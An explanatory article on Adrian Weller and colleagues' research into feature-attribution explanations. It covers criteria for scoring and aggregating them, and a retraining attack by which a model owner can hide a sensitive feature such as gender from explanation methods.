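# Adrian Weller's research on evaluating and manipulating feature-based explanations

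## What is a feature-based explanation, and why question it?

A feature-based explanation scores each input of a machine-learning model by how much it contributed to one output. For example, when a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might give the applicant's existing debts a large negative score, income a small positive one, and the postcode zero. Researchers also call these scores a feature attribution, and a procedure that produces them an explanation method. By 2020 they had published many explanation methods, but practitioners had few ways of choosing among them.

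That year Adrian Weller co-authored two papers on how far such scores should be trusted. He is a Director of Research in machine learning at Cambridge and head of Safe and Ethical AI at The Alan Turing Institute, according to the University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* page of July 2026. In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) asked how to measure the quality of an explanation and whether several could be combined into a better one. They proposed three numerical criteria and presented the work at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

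In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) asked whether the owner of a model could alter it so that its explanations hid its use of a feature such as gender or race. They found that retraining could do this with little loss of accuracy. They first presented the work at SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference in early 2020, and then published it at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI).

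### What the scores compare

An explanation method takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers, one for each feature. These numbers apply only to that input, so debts may dominate the explanation for one applicant and barely matter in the explanation for another.

To say what a feature contributed, one needs a case without it for comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to how people blame a cause by implicitly imagining its absence. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so explanation methods replace it with a reference value, called the baseline. Common baselines are zero, a black image, the average of the training data, or values drawn at random from that data.

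The choice of baseline changes what a score means. With a baseline of zero, the score for income compares the applicant with someone who earns nothing, while the training average compares them with a typical applicant. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that zero is often a poor default for images because black pixels are features too. A model might rely on a black patch, but setting those pixels to zero leaves the image unchanged, so the patch would get a score of zero.

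### How the main methods work

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network computes these rates for all the features. But a gradient describes the model's behavior only near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, so the method gives no credit to the model's only feature.

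Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value, which practitioners already inspect when they debug such models. In a nonlinear model, the scores need not add up to any particular quantity.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat region by looking at the whole route from the baseline x′ to the input x. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies by the distance travelled:

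IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the ReLU example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the distance is 2, and the feature receives the full score of 1. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and computing them takes between 20 and 300 gradient calls. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples to this claim and give four new sets of axioms, each of which only this method satisfies within a stated class of methods.

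SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members: let the members join one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. For feature i the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ over subsets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among all methods that approximate a prediction as a constant plus one score per feature, only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The constant and the scores must add up to the output, an absent feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model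 changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

The theorem does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. One version of SHAP replaces an unknown feature with values from the training data, regardless of the other features, which can create impossible combinations such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Another version averages only over values that are consistent with the known features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are statistically independent, which they seldom are. Exact calculation also requires a lot of computing, because even twenty features have more than a million subsets. SHAP therefore covers a family of approximations.

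*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simpler one. LIME switches parts of the input on and off, records the complicated model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights are chosen heuristically, and that one particular weighting makes the same regression compute Shapley values.

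Dimanov and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier experiment that gives reason to distrust this method. When the weights of image classifiers were replaced with random numbers, the method's pictures hardly changed.

### One function, several answers

A model that multiplies its two features, f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, outputs 2 at the input (2, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

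The gradient with respect to x1 is x2, and the gradient with respect to x2 is x1, which gives (1, 2). Multiplying by the input gives (2, 2), which sums to 4, although the output is 2. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding x1 first leaves the output at 0, because f(2, 0) = 0, and adding x2 then raises it to 2. Adding x2 first also leaves the output at 0, and adding x1 then raises it to 2. Each feature's average contribution is therefore 1.

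| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Question behind the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | How fast does the output change if this feature moves slightly? |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | How large a change would that rate give over the feature's whole value? |
| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | What does this feature add, on average, when it replaces its baseline? |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | What does this feature add as all features move together from the baseline? |

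The rows differ on whether x2 is twice as important as x1 or equally important. The arithmetic in each row is correct, but the rows measure different things. A small increase in x2 changes the output twice as much as the same increase in x1, yet neither feature produces any output without the other. A LIME-style linear model fitted to the four on/off combinations with equal weights also happens to give (1, 1), but it predicts 1.5 at the input where the true output is 2.

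The baseline matters just as much. With a baseline of (2, 0), x1 no longer differs from its reference value, and both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give (0, 2). Sarpong and Commey analyze the same function at (1, 1) and also conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines.

The methods in the last two rows of the table, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, can also disagree. When a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(x1, x2), and the input is (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, which determines the output, while Shapley values split it equally between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the example, concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Such disagreement is common on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median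 rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Who uses the scores

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) is an interview study of how organisations use explanations in practice. The team, which included Weller, presented its results in Barcelona in January 2020. It spoke to roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Fiddler Labs, a company, led around twenty of the interviews, with data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. The other thirty or so people came from about twenty organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. In conversations of thirty minutes to two hours, they described what they had deployed, for whom, and how they judged it.

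Feature scores were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common kind of score. The main readers were the engineers who had built the models, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people affected by the decisions rarely saw an explanation.

Engineers had good reasons to examine which features their models used. At one organisation, a model meant to detect raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. At another, which served lenders, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before launch to check that the model relied on the features a human would use. Customer support staff could use the same scores, which might attribute 55% of a decision to the customer's age.

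The interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations directly to customers. They said that explanations often clashed with expert judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidental pattern. They also mentioned slow computation, privacy risks, and a lack of agreement on what explanations were for. One research scientist felt that senior management had marketed explainability heavily, and in some places it had become a formality.

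The study's table of selected deployments includes six that used feature scores, and in three of these the organisation judged the explanations by completeness. Completeness is a weak test because Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values satisfy it by construction. Passing it confirms that the scores have the correct sum, but not that they are divided correctly among the features. These figures show that organisations were relying on scores they had few means of checking, though the sample was too small, and drawn too largely from one network of organisations, to show how common any practice was across industry.

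### Weller's argument about transparency

Weller had already set out his own view of what explanations are for. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, which became a book chapter in 2019, distinguishes eight types of transparency by audience and purpose. A developer wants to debug a system. A user may want to predict its behaviour, or to challenge one decision about credit or a prison sentence. Society at large wants to know its strengths and limits, an expert or regulator wants to audit it after something goes wrong, and others need to test it against safety standards. These six types are broadly good for society, in his view, provided that the explanations are faithful, meaning that they convey a true understanding without hiding important details. (This is wider than the correlation for which Bhatt, Weller and Moura later used the word.)

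In the remaining two types, the audience for the explanation is not the one who benefits from it. A company may explain a decision to keep a user comfortable, or explain a recommendation so that the user buys something. Weller cites a 1970s psychology experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. Their requests succeeded 60% of the time with no reason, 94% with a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% with an empty one (having to make copies). A deployer could soothe users with equally empty explanations. The experiment involved small favours between strangers, not loan decisions, so it supports this worry only by analogy. Weller also points out that even a faithful explanation may have been chosen from many faithful ones because it suited the deployer.

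He also argues that true information can do harm when everyone has it. In an example from the mathematician Frank Kelly, each driver takes 83 units of time to cross a road network. When all the drivers learn of a hidden link road and choose the best route for themselves, each takes 92 units. For self-driving cars, Weller suggests that the real goal is safety, and that effort put into full transparency might do more good if it went directly into making the cars safer.

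In the interviews, organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. In his earlier chapter, Weller argues instead that comparing an explanation with what a human finds relevant is unhelpful, because the aim is to learn what the system relies on. If a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a good explanation should highlight the snow, even if a zoologist would find that odd.

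### Scores as a test of fairness

A misleading score could do the most damage when people use it to judge fairness. Dimanov and colleagues describe a common suggestion to check a model's fairness by looking at the score of a sensitive feature, an attribute such as gender, race or age on which a decision should not unfairly depend. The model looks unfair if the score is high and fair if it is low.

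Researchers usually define group fairness in other terms. Three of the measures that Dimanov and colleagues used are these:

- **Demographic parity:** the model gives the good outcome to the same share of each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** among people who merit the good outcome, the same share of each group receives it.
- **Equal accuracy:** the model is right equally often for each group.

The measures can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay, and a model approves exactly those 90 people. The model satisfies equal opportunity and equal accuracy but fails demographic parity, because it approves 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

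None of the three definitions involves a feature's score. They compare results across groups, whereas a score for gender describes how the output for one person responds to the gender entry. A lender's model could ignore that entry but refuse everyone whose marital status is "wife". Changing only the gender entry would never change the output, so the gradient for gender would be zero, as would any Shapley value that fills in gender without regard to the other features. The version of SHAP that conditions on known features could still give gender some credit, since knowing a person's gender changes the odds that their status is "wife". Weller notes in his chapter that deleting a sensitive feature from the data is a widespread remedy for discrimination, but that a model may be able to reconstruct the feature from those that remain.

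## How can explanations be scored and combined?

Bhatt and colleagues proposed that a good explanation should have low explanation sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity. They drew on philosophers of science who had argued that an explanation should change in proportion to the thing it explains and leave out whatever is irrelevant. A computer can calculate all three without human judgment of the explanation.

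### The three criteria

Explanation sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes between nearby inputs that get the same output. For an input x, it uses the distances between the explanation of x and the explanation of each data point z that lies within a chosen radius r of x and has f(z) = f(x). The maximum version takes the largest of these distances, and the average version takes their mean.

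Faithfulness compares the scores with what the model does when features change. One picks a subset S of k features, sets them to the baseline, and records how far the output falls. One also adds up the scores g of the features in S. After repeating this for many subsets of the same size, one calculates the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

faithfulness = corr over subsets S of size k of [ Σ gᵢ for i in S,  f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) ]

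Complexity is the entropy of the scores. Each score becomes a share of the total, pᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σ|gⱼ|, and

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This equals zero when one feature has the whole score and reaches its maximum, ln d, when all d features have equal scores.

For example, the model f = 2x1 + x2 ignores a third feature, x3. With the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zero, setting x1, x2 and x3 to zero one at a time lowers the output by 2, 1 and 0, respectively.

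| Scores for x1, x2, x3 | Faithfulness | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.87 | 0 |
| (12, 11, 10) | 1 | 1.10 |

The scores (1, 0, 0) are the simplest, but they leave out x2. The scores (12, 11, 10) get perfect faithfulness even though x3 does nothing, because adding a constant to every score does not change the correlation. Using larger subsets does not fix this, since adding 10 to every score raises the sum for every subset of size k by 10k. The high complexity of (12, 11, 10) does not show that they are wrong either, because a correct explanation of a model that used all three features equally would be just as complex.

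Explanation sensitivity depends on the method. The gradient of this model is (2, 1, 0) everywhere, so its explanation sensitivity is zero. Gradient times input gives (2.2, 0.8, 0) at the nearby point (1.1, 0.8, 1), where the output is also 3, so its explanation moves by 0.28. That change is correct, since x1 contributes more of the output at the second point. A method that returned (1, 0, 0) for every input would have an explanation sensitivity of zero without using the model.

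### The experiments

Bhatt and colleagues tested six methods on neural networks trained on three tabular datasets: Adult (census records), Iris (measurements of 150 flowers) and MIMIC (intensive-care records, used here to predict sepsis). Four were the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The others were Shapley Sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity at the baseline and passes the differences back to the inputs.

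SHAP was the most faithful method on Adult and Iris. On MIMIC, each combination of baseline and subset size had a different winner:

| Method | Size 10, zero baseline | Size 10, average baseline | Size 20, zero baseline | Size 20, average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley Sampling | 0.59 | **0.58** | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | **0.63** |
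| Gradient times input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | **0.68** | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.84** | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

With subsets of 10 features, DeepLIFT's faithfulness score was 0.84 with a zero baseline and 0.54 with the training average as the baseline. With subsets of 20, the gradient was the worst method with one baseline and the best with the other. The size-20 results deserve less weight because the paper lists only 17 features for MIMIC and does not explain how a subset could contain 20. It also gives no margins of error for these scores. But the size-10 results are enough to show that a faithfulness score means little without its baseline, which Sarpong and Commey want every study to report.

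The criteria also conflicted, so the choice of method would have depended on whether someone wanted a stable explanation or a faithful one. SHAP was the most stable method on MIMIC, with the lowest average explanation sensitivity (0.005), but it had the lowest faithfulness at size 10. DeepLIFT had the highest explanation sensitivity on MIMIC (0.111) and the highest faithfulness in the first column.

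### When faithfulness measures disagree

Researchers have proposed many other measures of faithfulness, and these can rank the same explanations differently. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) constructed a model with four on/off features for which three common measures each rank a different explanation best. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when only the top-scoring features (here, the top two) remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those features are removed.

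| Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The scores in the top row exactly match the effect of switching off each feature alone. But the model relies on combinations of features, so the two features with the largest individual effects are not the pair with the largest combined effect.

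Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether each measure ranked the intact version higher. They either added random noise or shuffled the link between a feature's values and their effects. Across 13 datasets, the 2020 faithfulness correlation ranked the intact explanation higher 98% of the time. Infidelity worked for noise, but it ranked the intact explanation above the shuffled one only 35% of the time. Complexity ranked the intact explanation higher in only 32% of comparisons, because noise tends to inflate a few scores, which concentrates the total on fewer features. Low complexity may make an explanation easier to read, but it is not evidence that the explanation is right. The experiments did not include adding a constant to every score, so the 98% result does not resolve the problem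 with (12, 11, 10).

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods under 17 measures on eight datasets of documents such as forms and receipts. Several faithfulness measures, including the 2020 faithfulness correlation, ranked the methods in largely the same order. Infidelity and monotonicity each gave rankings that matched none of the others. Monotonicity checks whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change in order of their scores. The rankings by faithfulness correlation hardly changed whether the subsets covered 20%, 40% or 60% of the features.

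That stability is more encouraging than the MIMIC results, but Saifullah and colleagues had chosen the baselines beforehand. They tried several replacements for each type of input and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that every replacement removes information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from giving the model inputs unlike its training data. They also averaged ranks over many models and datasets, which can hide large variations within a single model or dataset.

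### Choosing a measure for credit denials

Shanklin and colleagues think that none of these measures is the true one. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is correct, but a list of scores could mean that the output depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce it, or that each score predicts a particular change. Defining a measure also requires choosing which altered inputs to test and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used.

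Shanklin and colleagues used as a case study the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. The notice must state the principal reasons for the decision, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for selecting the reasons. It groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for notices of a fixed length, this method gives the same ranking as a variant of faithfulness correlation.

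They then asked which parts of the procedure are justified in this setting. The law's purpose fairly clearly favours a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, because a notice should help people see where they fell short of approval. One of the regulator's examples compares them with applicants at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

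In this setting, it is unclear how to score factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

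Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Their approach can rule out a badly chosen reference applicant, but it does not produce a single correct measure, even for a use as closely regulated as this one.

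### Averaging several explanations

If no test can pick the best method, one might combine several. The simplest way is to average their scores for each feature. Bhatt and colleagues also considered the median, and voting rules for explanations that only rank the features. They proved that the error of the average explanation, measured against a hypothetical ideal one, is never larger than the average of the methods' errors. This does not prove their conclusion that aggregating does better than using one method alone.

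Suppose the ideal scores are (2, 1, 0). If two methods give (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), their errors cancel and the average is exactly right. But if they give (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the average is (1, 1, 1). Its error is 1.41, compared with 2.83 for the bad method and 0 for the good one. Averaging protects a user from picking the worst method, but the result is sometimes less accurate than the best method. The proof also assumes there is one ideal explanation, which is doubtful when the methods measure different things.

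Averaging can make explanations more complex too. The explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a complexity of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has a complexity of ln 2, or 0.69, the highest possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore designed two procedures that search for a simpler combination:

- **Gradient-descent style:** start at each explanation and move towards the average, one feature at a time, as long as complexity falls. Do the same from the average towards each explanation, and keep the simplest result. The search never backtracks, so it can get stuck.
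- **Region shrinking:** for every pair of explanations, find the simplest point on the line between them. Keep the best of these points and repeat.

They showed the results for one image, a handwritten 4 from the MNIST dataset. The simplest single explanation, from DeepLIFT, had a complexity of 3.688. The gradient-descent procedure lowered it to 3.575 and region shrinking to 3.208. A score spread evenly over 40 pixels has an entropy of 3.688, and one spread evenly over 25 pixels has an entropy of 3.208.

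The paper does not report whether the simpler explanations were still faithful, and the way region shrinking works gives some reason to doubt that they were. When two explanations agree on the sign of every feature, no mixture of them is simpler than the simpler of the two, because mixing spreads the shares out. The procedure can therefore improve on the simpler explanation only where the methods disagree about signs. For example, (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) average to (1, 0), with a complexity of zero. The aggregate leaves out the second feature even though it was important in both original explanations.

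### Explaining a case through its neighbours

To lower explanation sensitivity, Bhatt and colleagues introduced Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), which combines explanations of different inputs instead of explanations from different methods. It finds the training points closest to the test point, computes their Shapley values, and averages them, giving closer points more weight. For example, if one neighbour at distance 1 has scores (2, 1, 0) and another at distance 2 has scores (0, 1, 2), the weights are ⅔ and ⅓ and the average is (1.33, 1, 0.67). Bhatt and colleagues compare this to a doctor who diagnoses a patient partly by remembering similar patients.

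| | Adult: SHAP → AVA | Iris: SHAP → AVA | MIMIC: SHAP → AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average explanation sensitivity | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.22 → 0.13 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Maximum explanation sensitivity | 0.68 → 0.52 | 1.20 → 1.18 | 0.83 → 0.72 |
| Complexity | 1.94 → 1.93 | 1.36 → 1.24 | 2.33 → 2.61 |

Average explanation sensitivity fell on all three datasets, although the spreads were wide (0.16 ± 0.11 and 0.07 ± 0.07 on Adult). Complexity rose on MIMIC. The fall in sensitivity is unsurprising, since nearby test points share many neighbours. Averaging over the whole training set with equal weights would give every input the same explanation, so sensitivity would be zero.

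Bhatt and colleagues also proved that AVA's scores are Shapley values. The proof uses the fact that adding two games adds their Shapley values, so the weighted sum of the neighbours' scores is the Shapley value of a combined game, in which the value of each set of features is the weighted sum of its values in the neighbours' games. The theorem is correct, but the combined game is not the test point's own game. The test point affects the result only by determining which points are its neighbours and how much weight each one gets.

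This matters most near a decision boundary. AVA chooses neighbours by distance, regardless of their outputs, so a rejected applicant could receive an explanation made mostly from the scores of people the model approved. Selbæk and Hammer point out a related problem with SHAP scores, which is that they satisfy completeness, so a distance-weighted average of the neighbours' totals just averages the neighbours' outputs, and made-up scores with the same totals would predict equally well.

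Bhatt and colleagues do not report a faithfulness test on the test points themselves in the main text or appendices. Such a test could show how much accuracy AVA loses in exchange for its stability.

### Choosing the weights

Plain averaging gives every method the same weight. Bhatt and colleagues also considered weighted mixtures of two methods, and argued that explanation sensitivity is lowest when one method has weight 1 and the other 0. If that were true, mixing two methods would not reduce sensitivity below that of the less sensitive one.

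Combining two explanation methods can give a more stable explanation than either method alone. Suppose that between two neighbouring inputs, one method's scores change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while another's change from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Each explanation moves by 1.41. An equal mixture gives (0.5, 0.5) at both inputs and does not move, so the best weight is ½.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, worked out when mixing helps. Their theorem covers measures that take the form of an average squared error, including infidelity and a squared version of average explanation sensitivity. For any such measure Q, where lower is better, and weights wᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1,

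Q(mixture) = Σ wᵢ Q(method i) − weighted spread of the methods around the mixture

The spread is never negative, so the mixture's infidelity is never higher than the weighted average of the methods' infidelities, and the gain grows as the methods disagree more. In the earlier example with ideal scores of (2, 1, 0), the methods that gave (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) each have an infidelity of ⅓ when one removes a single feature at a time. Their spread is also ⅓, so the equal mixture has an infidelity of 0. For methods that give (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), the average infidelity is 4/3 and the spread is ⅔. The equal mixture therefore has an infidelity of ⅔, which is worse than using the first method alone, which has an infidelity of 0.

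Disagreement alone is therefore not enough, because the weights also matter. Decker and colleagues choose the weights separately for each prediction by minimising Q, a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Since the mixture can give all the weight to one method, the best mixture cannot be worse than the best single method. In practice, they have to estimate Q from a limited number of altered inputs, and they proved that the resulting loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number.

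They tested this on 500 ImageNet photographs, choosing the weights with 50 altered inputs and evaluating them on 200 new ones. Plain averaging had a higher (worse) average explanation sensitivity than the best individual method on four of five image models. On VGG16, guided backpropagation scored 0.515, the plain average 0.596, and the optimised mixture 0.424. In a second experiment, with a partly different set of models and methods, plain averaging had a lower faithfulness correlation than the best individual method on all five models. Mixtures optimised for infidelity had a higher faithfulness correlation than every individual method on all five, although some of the gains were small (from 0.319 to 0.325 on MobileNetV2). This is reassuring given the doubts about infidelity, because the weights had not been chosen to improve faithfulness correlation.

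The weights varied widely between images, spanning almost the whole range from 0 to 1 for many methods, and the methods given the most weight differed between models. This contradicts the 2020 claim that the best weight lies at one end of that range, and it means that a user cannot find good weights once and reuse them.

Optimising for one criterion can still harm another. On VGG16, the mixture optimised for infidelity had an average explanation sensitivity of 0.644, worse than that of the plain average. Guided backpropagation had the lowest explanation sensitivity of any single method on three of the five models, but its pictures hardly changed when researchers randomised a network's weights. Optimising for explanation sensitivity alone gives no reason to avoid it. Decker and colleagues therefore recommend optimising for both criteria together. They also recommend including methods that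 work in different ways, because a weakness that all the methods share carries over to the mixture. For example, a feature that every method scores as zero will also score zero in any weighted average of them.

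## Can a model be trained to hide a sensitive feature?

The measures above test explanations of unaltered models. But a company that expects a regulator to inspect its explanations has a reason to alter its model first. Dimanov and colleagues showed how such a company could retrain its model so that explanation methods give a sensitive feature very little weight, which they call an explanation attack.

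### The retraining method

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For one person, the loss used here is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The attack takes a trained model and continues training it with an extra term:

L′ = L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

Here L is the usual loss, n is the number of people in the training data, and xᵢⱼ is person i's value for the sensitive feature j. The extra term is the average size of the loss's gradient with respect to that value, multiplied by a weight α. Training therefore favors parameters that keep the predictions accurate but make the loss nearly flat with respect to, say, gender. If α is too large, the model ignores every feature and gives everyone the same output.

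A flat loss implies a flat output. Because L = −ln p, where p is the output probability, the slope of p is p times the slope of L, apart from the sign. Since p is at most 1, the output is never steeper than the loss. For example, if p = 0.8 and the loss has a slope of 0.05, the output has a slope of 0.04.

But the penalty applies only at the values that occur in the training data. Suppose gender g is either 0 or 1, and the model's output is 3g² − 2g³. The slope is 6g − 6g², which is zero at both 0 and 1, so everyone's gradient-based gender score is zero. Yet the output is 0 for one gender and 1 for the other. Dimanov and colleagues wrote that their method might learn a function that has a very low slope at the training points but still treats the two groups differently.

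### Why other scores can fall too

When the gradient falls, so does gradient times input. LIME's score for gender will also be small if the output barely changes with gender near the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP all approximate the model with a linear function around an input. (Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on altered inputs.) The methods differ only in which surrounding inputs they use and how they measure the fit. Guided backpropagation does not fit this scheme, but it is still a variant of the gradient.

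The attack can fail, depending on which surrounding inputs an explanation method uses. In the example above, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a person with g = 1 the full score of 1, because the route from 0 to 1 includes the steep middle. In a model with many features, the route may miss the steep part, and the score for gender can then be low. There is therefore no mathematical guarantee that the penalty will lower all six methods' scores, so its effect has to be tested by experiment.

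### An unfair model that ignores age

Dimanov and colleagues also asked how unfair a model could be if it did not use the sensitive feature at all. In their example, five people apply for something desirable, such as a loan. The one young applicant deserves it, as do two of the four mature applicants. The model ignores age and uses only another feature, x1. It accepts the two deserving mature applicants and refuses everyone else.

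| Measure | Young | Mature |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity: deserving applicants accepted | 0 of 1 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Equal accuracy: correct decisions | 0 of 1 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Demographic parity: all applicants accepted | 0 of 1 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The gaps in the first two rows are as large as they can be, but the gap in demographic parity can grow. If another 96 deserving mature people with similar values of x1 apply, the model accepts 98 of 100 mature applicants and still none of the young ones.

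As with the lender that refused everyone listed as a wife, the gradient for the sensitive feature is zero and the unfairness comes from another feature, here x1. If x1 were the length of an applicant's credit history, a young person might be refused for having had less time to build one. One young applicant isn't enough to judge a real model, but the example only needs to show that such a model is possible. A model can treat young people arbitrarily badly even when its score of zero for age is correct.

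### A wrong inference or a wrong explanation

In the five-person example, the explanation correctly shows that the model does not use age, but it is a mistake to infer that the model is fair. With a retrained model, the explanation itself can be wrong, because the model may still use gender while the explanation gives gender a score near zero.

A better explanation method might reveal that a model still uses gender, but it would not help with the five-person model, which has no hidden use of age to reveal. An auditor has to compare outcomes between groups to find that model's unfairness.

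In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning* (December 2020), Dimanov describes the attack as using fairness as a proxy for an explanation's fidelity, meaning how accurately it describes the model. This proxy is weak because an unfair model can have an accurate explanation, as in the five-person example. A retrained model that is still unfair may have switched from using gender to using marital status, so showing that its explanations are wrong requires evidence that it still uses gender.

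### The experiments

Dimanov and colleagues tried the attack on ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. They targeted age, gender and race in both the Adult dataset and COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants in Florida. In a German credit dataset they targeted age and gender, and in a bank's marketing records, age and marital status. The models were small neural networks with zero to nine hidden layers of 100 units each, and the team trained each design from ten random starting points. They retrained the models on the training data and also tested them on records not used in training.

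They looked mainly at how the sensitive feature ranked among all the features, because an attack that shrank every score equally would not have hidden it. The table shows the number of people in the Adult data for whom gender ranked among the five most important features, averaged over ten runs of a network with five hidden layers.

| Method | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1,985 | 0.1 |
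| Gradient times input | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| LIME | 4,029 | 28.6 |
| SHAP | 3,821 | 0.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2,904 | 0 |

These counts are for the training data, but the rankings shifted in the same way on the test data. The fall is large for every method, but gender had rarely been the most important feature in the original models. It ranked first for an average of 106 people under SHAP, 63 under gradient times input and about one under LIME. The Adult results therefore show that the attack can hide a fairly important feature, but not that it can hide one that dominates a model's decisions.

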